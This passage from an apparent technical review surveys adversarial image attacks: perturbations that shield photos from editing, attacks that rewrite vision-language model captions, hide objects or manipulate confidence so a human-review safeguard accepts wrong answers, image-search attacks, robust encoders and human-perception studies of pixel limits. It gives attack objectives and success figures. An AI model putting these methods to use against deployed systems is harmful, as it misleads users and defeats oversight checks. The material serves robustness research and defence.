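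SRIM's advantage comes partly from making more visible changes, a difference that ε and the average pixel change don't measure. At 4 file steps, the root-mean-square change was about 3 steps for all three methods, but the protected photo's LPIPS score was 0.21 with SRIM, 0.15 with Mist and 0.07 with PhotoGuard. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at an equal LPIPS score of 0.10. At the image size where each protection was weakest, SRIM still changed the edits about twice as much as the best older method (0.341 to 0.159), so the choice of what to attack matters more than a few extra file steps.

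Smaller tests on other generators show the same trend. *SPIN* (2026) reports that on InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3, a larger ε strengthens protection but harms the picture. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), a perturbation of 2 file steps noticeably disturbed the edits, and one of 16 turned them into unrecognizable patterns.

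Later processing of a published picture can weaken all of these protections. The faintest perturbations generally weaken most, so a limit of 4 file steps may protect a picture much less than these direct tests suggest. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that perturbations with a larger pixel budget can survive processing better, but they make the picture noisier.

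## Vision-language models: moving an answer through the image encoder

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. An image encoder, often CLIP's, cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. A projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them with the question. The language model gets no other information about the picture, so an attacker who changes these vectors can affect the caption, the answers and the model's confidence in them. Many image search systems have no language model and compare the encoder's vectors directly.

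The image encoder is usually a small part of a vision-language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacked four models whose encoders contained between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. The attack computed gradients only through the encoder, which took about 100 seconds per picture on Qwen2.5-VL. A search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

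One method can attack several tasks, but not equally well. *DarkLLM* (2026) tests a single method on classification, captioning and image search with CLIP-type encoders, and reports success on only about 19% of captions.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Some systems act on a model's answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked this safeguard. Their perturbation has to leave every character of the answer unchanged while it lowers the confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. With c for the confidence score, the attack on a wrong answer is

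maximize c(x + r) over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε, 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1 and answer(x + r) = answer(x)

For a correct answer, the attacker minimizes c instead. The attacker runs PGD for 15 steps and keeps the most damaging image that leaves the answer unchanged.

An attack can lower the probability of an answer without changing the answer, because the answer, like a classifier's label, depends only on which option scores highest. For example, if the logit for "yes" is 5 higher than the logit for "no", an attack can cut the gap to 1, which lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 73%.

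Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3) on three sets of questions about photographs (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE). For each pairing of model and question set, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They attacked seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and the output of small classifiers trained on the model's hidden activations.

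They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83. An attack limited to 8 file steps lowered it to 0.09 or less in all twelve combinations.

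Only one of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set stayed above 0.5, at 0.52. In that combination, the attack moved the score by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.33 for the same kind of score on the other models.

These figures assume that the attacker knows which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested, on two scores, an attacker who instead treats the model's high confidence as a sign of correctness. The AUROC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. They also simulated a safeguard that accepts 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected.

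The study also tried limits of 2, 4 and 16 file steps. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that at all four limits, for every model and question set, the attack moved the hidden activations along a direction that separates correct from wrong answers. The same mechanism is therefore at work at 2 steps, but they don't report an AUROC for each limit, so we can't tell how much weaker the attack gets there.

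At 8 steps, the altered images had a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892. Saving the original as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. Some altered images scored much worse than average, with an LPIPS as high as 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small, say that a viewer can notice it in a minority of images on close inspection, and decline to claim that it is invisible. Their caution is justified, because a slight crop moves edges without adding noise, so similar LPIPS scores don't mean that the two changes are equally easy to spot.

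### Holding more of the output fixed

The attack gets weaker when it has to preserve more than the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also capped how far the probabilities of all possible next words could shift, measured by the KL divergence. The table gives the average AUROC of one of the trained classifiers, all at a limit of 8 file steps.

| What the attack must preserve | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 |
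| The answer | 0.02 |
| The answer, and word probabilities to within 0.2 | 0.31 |
| The answer, and word probabilities to within 0.05 | 0.50 |

The average doesn't show how the models differed. With the tightest cap, Gemma's confidence still ranked wrong answers above correct ones, while the other three models scored close to 0.5 or above it.

Long answers also constrain the attacker. When the models wrote answers of roughly 90 tokens, only about 3% of the search's moves left the text unchanged. The attack still pushed the trained classifiers below 0.5 on Gemma and Molmo, but they stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA.

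An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker can access. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a second, independent model judge whether the first model's answer was correct. On average, the second model's AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images made to mislead only the first model. It dropped to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients. Every attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 file steps.

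### A wrong caption and a chosen caption

Zini and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted caption attacks on the same models. The untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from the original, and the targeted attack pulls it towards the output for another, randomly chosen photograph. They then used a small language model to judge whether the new one-sentence caption had lost the original meaning or matched the target's. Their limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the change to each pixel value appear to refer to a scale from 0 to 1, which would be about 13, 26 and 51 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

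| Model | Untargeted: 13 / 26 / 51 steps | Targeted: 13 / 26 / 51 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% / 97.7% / 97.5% | 9.2% / 20.9% / 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2 | 99.8% / 99.8% / 99.8% | 41.2% / 47.1% / 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% / 99.6% / 99.4% | 26.4% / 27.7% / 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% / 95.7% / 97.1% | 2.0% / 1.6% / 1.6% |

The targeted attack failed to produce the chosen caption for most pictures. Quadrupling the limit hardly helped except on Qwen, which suggests that the attack was restricted more by its search of 50 moves than by the limit. These limits are also large. Zini and colleagues describe one example at 13 steps as indistinguishable from the original, but 51 steps is a fifth of the range from black to white.

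Attacks can succeed at a smaller limit if the search is much longer. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP's encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model, using gradients computed through the whole model. They ran targeted attacks for 10,000 iterations on 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. The success rate was close to 100% at limits of both 4/255 and 8/255.

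Untargeted attacks on the same model were about as damaging. Malik and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and the average score fell from 100 to 10 at 4 steps and to 5 at 8 steps. So at 4 steps an attacker can get either a wrong caption or one of their choosing, at least when the model has no defences and the attacker has gradients for all of it.

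### One sentence is not the whole picture

Making a model produce a given sentence is still only a limited success, because the user may ask another question. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, therefore asked the model several questions about each altered image. In their strictest test, an attack succeeded only if the model named the target object, said it was in the picture, and said the original object was not.

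Their attack adapts the matching method of Sabour and colleagues. A token here is one of the vectors that the language model receives for a particular region of the image. With fᵢ for the token at position i and xₜ for the target image, the attack is

maximize the average of cos(fᵢ(x + r), fᵢ(xₜ)) over all positions i, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

where the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Qwen3-VL supplies four tokens for each position, and the attack matches all of them. They tested it on 469 pairs of photographs.

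| Limit (file steps) | Qwen3-VL: target reported present | Qwen3-VL: all three conditions | Qwen2.5-VL: target reported present | Qwen2.5-VL: all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 16 steps, Qwen3-VL met all three conditions for 72% of the pairs. Some of the "yes" answers about the target would have occurred anyway. A weaker attack that almost never got the target named still produced them for 8% of pairs at 1 file step, perhaps because some pairs showed closely related things. Most of the 35% at 2 steps is therefore a real effect. A language model scored all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check its scores against human judgments.

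A comparison attack trained the image to elicit one word, such as "dog", in reply to one question. It often succeeded on that question but met all three conditions for only about 24% of pairs, and raising the limit from 4 to 16 steps didn't improve this. Nothing in the training objective required removing the original object from the tokens, so other questions could still reveal it. The amount of output the attacker specifies therefore depends less on caption length than on how many different questions the model must answer consistently with the false content.

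The matching attack is far from exact. Each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, while its four tokens contain 16,384 numbers. As at CaffeNet's Conv2, the attacker has fewer values to adjust than activations to match. When Zhang and colleagues matched only three of the four tokens at a limit of 4 steps, full success rose from 38% to 50%, so the original search had not reached the highest success possible within that limit. Matching only the remaining token gave 13%, so it matters which tokens the attacker leaves out.

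Partial success can mislead a user too. At 4 steps, 42% of the altered images made Qwen3-VL report the target but failed one of the other two conditions. The model's answer often combined the two pictures into a plausible scene, such as the target's tabby cat lying on the original's sunlit stone steps.

Videos were easier to attack than still images. With every pixel value changed by at most one file step, the target appeared in the answers for 70% of 128 pairs of clips, and 36% met all three conditions. At 2 steps, these rose to 91% and 63%. The videos came from a different collection, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen3-VL also encodes frames in pairs, so a clip may give the attacker two sets of pixels to alter for each set of tokens. Zhang and colleagues fed the altered frames directly to the model and didn't test whether the effect survives video compression.

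### Image search and the tracing of originals

An attacker can mislead an image search just by moving a picture's vector closer to a wrong database entry than to the right one. Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) studied systems in *ARIA* that trace a picture found online to a trusted original, so that people can see whether someone has edited the picture they found.

One system, designed to find the original of an edited picture, ranked the right original first for 80.1% of edited pictures, out of a database of more than two million. An untargeted attack with a limit of 8 file steps reduced this to 0.0%, and the original didn't appear among the first hundred results. Li and colleagues saved the altered pictures as JPEG files before testing them, so the perturbations survived ordinary compression.

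A second system was meant to do the opposite and avoid matching an edited picture to its original, because the original's records would then make the edit seem authentic. The attacker wants a specific match, but it is easy to produce because the two pictures already look alike. The attack reduced the system's score for keeping them apart from 81% to 23%.

Adversarial training worked well for the first system. A version trained with a limit of 4 steps found the right original for 91.6% of edited pictures without an attack and 85.1% with an attack at 8 steps. On a smaller database, with distorted rather than edited pictures, it found the right original for 50.6% of pictures with an attack at 16 steps but only 9.8% at 32.

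Undefended search systems remain vulnerable at much lower limits. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) includes tests of ordinary PGD, with ten iterations and a limit of 2 file steps, on systems that match photographs with captions. Against a version of CLIP with a transformer image encoder, the attack succeeded in 55% of searches in one direction and 67% in the other. The same images succeeded only 7% to 14% of the time against three other models, including another version of CLIP. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a search engine uses would need a larger change or a better method.

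### Encoders trained to resist

The perturbation enters through the encoder, so the obvious defence is to replace the encoder. FARE fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on attacked images while keeping its vectors close to the original ones, so that it still works with existing language models. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the vectors close limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took encoders trained on captioned web images with attacks applied throughout training, as Wang and colleagues had done for their ImageNet record, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

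The table compares three versions of LLaVA, each with a different encoder of the same size. The captions are for photographs from COCO, and the answers are to questions from OKVQA, which require outside knowledge.

| Attack | CLIP: captions / answers | FARE: captions / answers | Web-trained robust encoder: captions / answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 / 56% | 109 / 52% | 120 / 54% |
| 4 file steps | 13 / 12% | 67 / 30% | 102 / 48% |
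| 8 file steps | 6 / 8% | 49 / 23% | 81 / 35% |
| 8 file steps, stronger search | 2 / 0% | 18 / 8% | 53 / 27% |

With the web-trained encoder, an attack at 4 steps does fairly little damage, and performance on unaltered pictures barely drops here. The drop is larger for reading text in images, where accuracy without an attack falls from 43% to 39%. The last two rows have the same limit, but the stronger search removes nearly two-thirds of FARE's remaining caption score.

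Refining the fine-tuning has brought smaller gains. The method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beats FARE at 8 steps by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points on captions and 1.4 percentage points on answers.

Malik and colleagues also tried to defend the language model instead of the encoder. They trained the projector and language model on attacked images while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100 to 55, and under the stronger attack it was zero, apparently because the language model can't recover information that the ordinary encoder has already lost. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the average caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%.

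When the attacks aimed for a caption chosen by the attacker, FARE blocked some of them at a limit of 4 file steps, but most succeeded at 8. The web-trained encoder resisted them at both limits, though a test on 25 photographs can't show how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

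## Whether a limit on each pixel matches what people see, and what can replace it

Even a small ε allows some changes that people notice, and the limit on each pixel also rules out some changes that they don't.

### The same limit on sky and on grass

Suppose an attack brightens a random half of a photograph's pixels by 8 levels and darkens the other half by 8. This adds visible grain to clear sky, where neighbouring values differ by a level or so, but is hard to see in grass, where they often differ by 30. The L-infinity norm is 8 in both places. SSIM, which compares local contrast and structure, is 0.49 for the sky and 0.97 for the grass if their pixel values have standard deviations of 1 and 30 respectively.

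Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, altered photographs to hide an object from a vision-language model and saw that the noise was most visible in uniform areas and least visible in textured ones. FGSM changes each pixel by ±ε regardless of texture, so an ε that suits a forest scene may be too large for a portrait against a plain wall.

### A shift that breaks the limit unseen

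Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right gives every pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. Where a dark roof (value 40) meets a bright sky (value 220), a pixel at the edge changes by 180. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but that change exceeds every limit discussed so far.

Small shifts and rotations can also fool networks. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) discusses two images from earlier work that were altered this way, a dog that a network labelled a cat and a horse that it labelled a truck. Both look almost the same as the originals, but in each image at least one pixel value changed by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed.

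*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to resist changes within a per-pixel limit still fail on small rotations and shifts. It argues that defending against any single, easily defined type of perturbation is unlikely to be enough. A real attacker has no reason to stay within ε if another kind of change fools the network and people don't notice it.

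### What people recognize at 26 file steps

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether an image altered within a limit always looks the same as the original. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the originals, a second saw altered versions that the researchers had tried to keep similar to the originals, and a third saw versions designed to mislead people as well as the network.

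For the L-infinity test, they ran PGD on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 0.1, or about 26 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. After each PGD step, they adjusted the image to raise its SSIM score for one group and lower it for the other. They ran similar tests with the L2 norm and L0, which counts the changed pixels. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

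| Limit | Images | Originals | Kept similar | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |

With the same ε of 0.1, people recognized 79% of one set of images and 36% of the other. Even 79% is significantly below the score for the originals. Correct labels are also a lenient test of invisibility, because a person can recognize a horse and still see the noise covering the picture. At 26 steps on images this small, the change is perceptible.

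Limits in the other norms didn't guarantee that people would read an image correctly either. For the L0 test, one of the researchers edited digits by hand, changing about 4% of the pixels, and people misread nearly all of the edited digits. People made fewer mistakes in the L2 test than in the L-infinity test, even though the L2 limit of 6 permits a slightly larger total change than the L-infinity limit of 0.1, which allows an L2 norm of at most 5.5 on these images. The researchers built the images for these two tests differently, so the result doesn't prove that L2 is the better norm, but it doesn't support the idea that spreading a change evenly makes it harder to see.

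The limit of 0.1 is also unusually high. Sharif and colleagues took it from Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it on preprocessed CIFAR-10 photographs with a different pixel scale. Converted to the scale of ordinary images, that limit would be closer to 13 steps than 26. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might rule out images that mislead people.

### People on the standard CIFAR-10 test

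Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on images attacked within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 file steps. They had trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

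On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the images invalid.

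In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had added enough of a wrong animal or vehicle for people to see it. In most of the others, the attack left nothing people could clearly recognize. The limit let the attacker change what the invalid images show, so the network's wrong answers on them are not evidence that it recognizes images less well than people do.

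The 90% estimate is rough. The three testers belonged to the research team, and each saw the attacked images before the clean ones. Judging by the figures, they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the perturbation didn't cause all of the errors. Still, every tester's accuracy fell by at least 21%, which is hard to explain by small, blurry originals alone.

The robust accuracies of around 75% on the public leaderboard should therefore be compared with a human score that may be nearer 90% than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues also forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as models and training sets grow. The agreement is suggestive, but the forecast is an extrapolation and the human score comes from only three people.

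### Choices that shift at 2 file steps

A change can leave an object recognizable and still influence the viewer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this with much smaller perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Their co-authors include Goodfellow and Shlens, who helped introduce the L-infinity limit in 2014.

In a first experiment, 38 people saw each image briefly and chose between its true class and the attacker's class. The attack could change each pixel by at most 32 file steps. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the control. But a perturbation of 32 steps might just have covered up the parts of the picture that people needed.

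The next three experiments therefore used limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with no time limit. In each, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In the most informative one, an attack had pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. People had to pick the version that looked more like a cat on some questions, and the one that looked more like a truck on others. Someone who always picked the noisier picture would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

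People's choices matched the attack more often than chance at every limit, and the effect grew as the limit rose. At a limit of 2 steps, people's choices matched it on 52% of trials, while those of a network not used to make the images matched it on 85.3%.

The effect at 2 steps is tiny, but with so many participants it is statistically clear. Even perturbations at the smallest limit tested were therefore not imperceptible, if that means having no influence on a viewer. They did pass a reasonable test of imperceptibility in the ordinary sense, because people labeling single images made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues didn't find that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture in a plain sky, than to less visible ones, so noticing a change and being influenced by it may be partly separate.

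An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), is more sceptical. It reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and possible answers. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because 52% is also near chance. The side-by-side comparison was designed to detect small effects, and asking two questions about the same pair addresses much of the concern about educated guesses.

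People could still name objects at 16 steps in this study but failed on hundreds of images at 8 steps in the CIFAR-10 test. Several differences could explain this. The CIFAR-10 images were only 32 pixels wide, compared with 256 in this study, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested people only on images that had fooled a very robust network, which they had attacked directly. As Engstrom and colleagues found with hidden representations, an attack on a robust network tends to add recognizable parts of the target to the image. Anyone claiming that a certain ε is imperceptible therefore needs to specify the image size, the attacked network and the viewers' task.

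### Putting the changes where texture hides them

One remedy keeps the per-pixel limit but discourages changes in smooth areas. *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* (Clements and Lao, 2022) adds such a rule to PGD in three versions. They guide each step using the variance of nearby pixels, local SSIM, or thresholds that separate light and dark groups of pixels.

When the attacks were compared at equal average SSIM on a defended CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 63.4% of images, the threshold-based version on 68.1%, the variance-based version on 76.0% and the SSIM-based version on 79.6%. The SSIM-based version has an unfair advantage because it is designed to preserve the score used to match the images. But 86 people also rated the images from 1 (best) to 5, and they rated all three versions better than PGD. On the defended network, the three versions averaged 2.90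 to 2.99, compared with 3.87 for PGD. The per-pixel limit can therefore remain as a ceiling while a second rule sets how much of it to use in each part of the image.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues dropped the limit on each pixel. Their attack, VIP, hides an object from a vision-language model by reducing the attention that the image encoder gives to that part of the picture. The search stops once it meets the goal of hiding the object. They ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and asked the model whether the object was there. The table compares the attack without a limit to versions that can change each pixel value by at most 20 or 51 steps out of 255 (51 steps is 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale).

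| Model | Limit (file steps) | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 51 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 51 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

The pictures looked better by both measures without a limit than with a limit of 51 steps. The unlimited attack also hid the object more often on BLIP2-T5, but slightly less often on Instruct-BLIP. The pictures looked best with a limit of 20 steps, but the object stayed visible to the model three to five times as often as with no limit. No two settings have equal LPIPS scores, so the table can't show which kind of attack is stronger at equal visibility.

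Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the poor results at 51 steps to texture, arguing that different regions need different limits and that one high limit leads to visible noise in flat areas such as the sky. That can't be the whole explanation, because a limit never forces an attack to change a pixel, and an attack without a limit could make all the same changes there. The difference more likely comes from the search, which may have stopped at different points or followed different paths in the two versions. The comparison shows that a loose limit doesn't make a picture look good, and that an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds can work without a limit.

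### Limits on features instead of pixels

Glaze limits LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's activations over the whole image. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) instead set a separate limit for every neuron in a chosen layer. They hoped this would let an attack strengthen or weaken details already in the picture, such as a dog's fur, without spreading noise over the background.

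A fixed limit on each activation works badly, because a change of 1 may be huge for one neuron and trivial for another. The attack therefore uses the distribution of each neuron's activations over the training images, and limits how many percentiles an activation may move. Suppose a neuron's values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the original value is 0, the 50th percentile, it may move as far as the 40th or 60th, which means staying between −0.25 and 0.25. If the original value is 2, near the 98th percentile, it may fall to 1.16 or rise without limit. The rule allows more movement at the extremes, where the network has rarely seen examples and probably draws few distinctions.

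The choice of layer also matters. A limit placed after a ReLU would not restrict even large changes among negative values, because the ReLU turns them all into zero. Many networks also have shortcuts that carry information around a block of layers. A limit inside the block does not restrict what passes through the shortcut, and in one example the resulting image looked unnatural. Xu and colleagues place their limits before a ReLU, at a point that all the information must pass through.

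In the visibility test, people saw pairs of original and altered photographs for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. If they took the altered photograph for the real one 50% of the time, they couldn't tell the two apart. The study covered 37 attack settings and 252 people. The clearest result comes from an adversarially trained ResNet-152. With one setting of the feature limit, people took the altered image for the real one in 36% of cases, and the attack succeeded on 97% of images. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, with a limit of 5 file steps, fooled people about equally often but succeeded on only 37% of images.

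These attacks rank differently under the L2 and L-infinity norms. At a limit of 10 steps, the basic iterative method succeeded 58% of the time, with an average L2 norm of 14.5. A tighter version of the feature limit succeeded 61% of the time. Because it concentrated the change in a few detailed places, its L2 norm was only 6.7, but its largest change to a pixel averaged about 28 steps.

But the big advantage appears only on the defended network. On an ordinary ResNet-50, where nearly every attack succeeded, the iterative method and the feature limit gave similar results. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, so part of the gain comes from using changes that the network wasn't trained to resist. The feature limit may still better describe what people overlook, but this test can't separate the two explanations.

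### Adding a per-pixel limit to an L1 attack

An L1 limit lets an attacker spend the whole permitted change on a few pixels and turn them from black to white. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, asked how much of an L1 attack's success depends on such large changes. They kept the limit on the total and added one on each value:

‖r‖₁ ≤ B, ‖r‖∞ ≤ c and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

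On ImageNet the total B was 20, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Without the second limit, c, an attacker could use up that total by changing just 20 values from 0 to 1. With c at 4/255, the attacker has to change at least 1,275 values to use all of it.

The second limit reduced the attacks' success on ordinary networks only slightly. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, a limit of 32 file steps or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. Measured visibility fell most for APGD-L1, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and works within an L1 limit. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, a limit of 4 file steps lowered its success rate from 89.4% to 85.5% and its median LPIPS score by about 68%, from 0.0155 to 0.0049. For FMN-L1, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, a limit of 8 file steps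 lowered the success rate by 1.4 percentage points and LPIPS by 38%.

These gains might not matter much to a viewer. Both APGD-L1 scores are far below the LPIPS limit of 0.05 at which most artists in the Glaze survey were willing to post their work, though the two studies may have computed LPIPS differently. But an average over the image can miss the few bright specks that the extra limit removes. When Shirian and colleagues compared perturbations with the same total on the same photographs, the extra limit reduced the median largest change from about 117 file steps to 4. They didn't test whether people could see the difference, and they say that a lower LPIPS doesn't show that a change is imperceptible.

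Against a robust network trained with L-infinity limits, however, none of the extra limits tested preserved 95% of APGD-L1's success. This may be because the network already resists small changes everywhere, so the attack has to rely on a few large ones.

### Why clipping afterwards fails

A quicker way to add the second limit seems to be to run the usual L1 attack and then cut any change larger than c down to c. Shirian and colleagues compared this with a search that stays within both limits at every step, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images and limits of 4 on the total change and 16 file steps on each pixel.

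| Attack | Success after late clipping | Success with the limit in the search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 points |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 points |

Clipping each pixel's change only after the search can discard most of the attack without moving the discarded change to other pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten pixels, one with a weight of 1 and nine with a weight of 0.9, and the total change may not exceed 1. The best L1 attack puts the whole change on the first pixel and moves the score by 1. Clipping that change to 0.1 leaves nine-tenths of the permitted total unused, and the score moves by only 0.1. A search that applies both limits from the start changes each of the ten pixels by 0.1 and moves the score by 0.1 × (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 0.91.

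The two attacks probably differ because they have different objectives. FMN-L1 is designed to find a perturbation that only just changes the label, so almost any cut to the perturbation undoes the change. APGD-L1 keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its perturbation can be cut to some extent and still change the label.

PGD's own clipping does less harm because later steps can make up for what it removes. But when someone compares limits by taking an attack designed for one and trimming its output to fit another, any failure may come from the trimming.

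### The case for keeping the limit

The L-infinity limit is easy to enforce exactly. Each value's allowed range depends only on its original value, so clipping takes one comparison per value, and anyone with both images can check the result by subtraction. The combined limit on L1 attacks is harder to enforce because it requires a numerical search for a threshold at each step. The feature limits are harder still, because the attacker changes pixels and affects the neurons only indirectly. Xu and colleagues use a penalty that grows steeply as a neuron approaches its limit, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

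A limit on each pixel also makes results comparable. If two papers use the same images, a limit of 8/255 allows the same perturbations in both. A limit on features depends on the reference network, the chosen layer and the training images, so another team would have to reproduce all of these. A learned measure such as LPIPS is itself a network, and a search that optimizes against it for hundreds of steps may find changes that are more visible than their scores indicate.

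SSIM needs no trained network, but like ε, it can rate similar-looking images as different and different-looking images as similar. Sharif and colleagues found that the slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36 against the original, though the two look almost the same. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. Replacing ε with a single SSIM threshold would therefore change which images are misjudged, but some still would be.

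One argument for L-infinity over L2 is that it can stop an attacker from changing an image's true class. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a set of lecture slides (Goodfellow, 2018), compares real MNIST digits from different classes. One pair, a 7 and a 9, has an L2 distance of 3.21, so an L2 limit of that size would let an attacker replace the 7 with the real 9, which would change the correct label. The L-infinity distance between the same two digits is 0.996, almost the full range of pixel values. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 therefore rules out that replacement, though it allows a much larger total change.

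The argument is strong for black-and-white digits, where changing the shape of a stroke means switching pixels between black and white. It is weaker for small colour photographs, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that 8 steps can be enough to make people see another animal. They call the L-infinity form of the attack flawed and argue for one that accounts for whether an altered image still fits its label. They also propose removing the invalid images from the existing test, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Removing them takes little work, but the list of invalid images comes from attacks on one network, and an attack on another may spoil different images.

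Two attacks with the same ε can change each pixel by the same maximum amount, but the images they produce may not look equally altered, as the tests of SRIM and PhotoGuard on large photographs showed. The L-infinity limit works well for ranking defences, where it matters that every attack is allowed the same maximum change. A claim that people won't notice the change needs evidence about the finished images, and Sharif and colleagues recommend testing the images on people as well as reporting perceptual scores.
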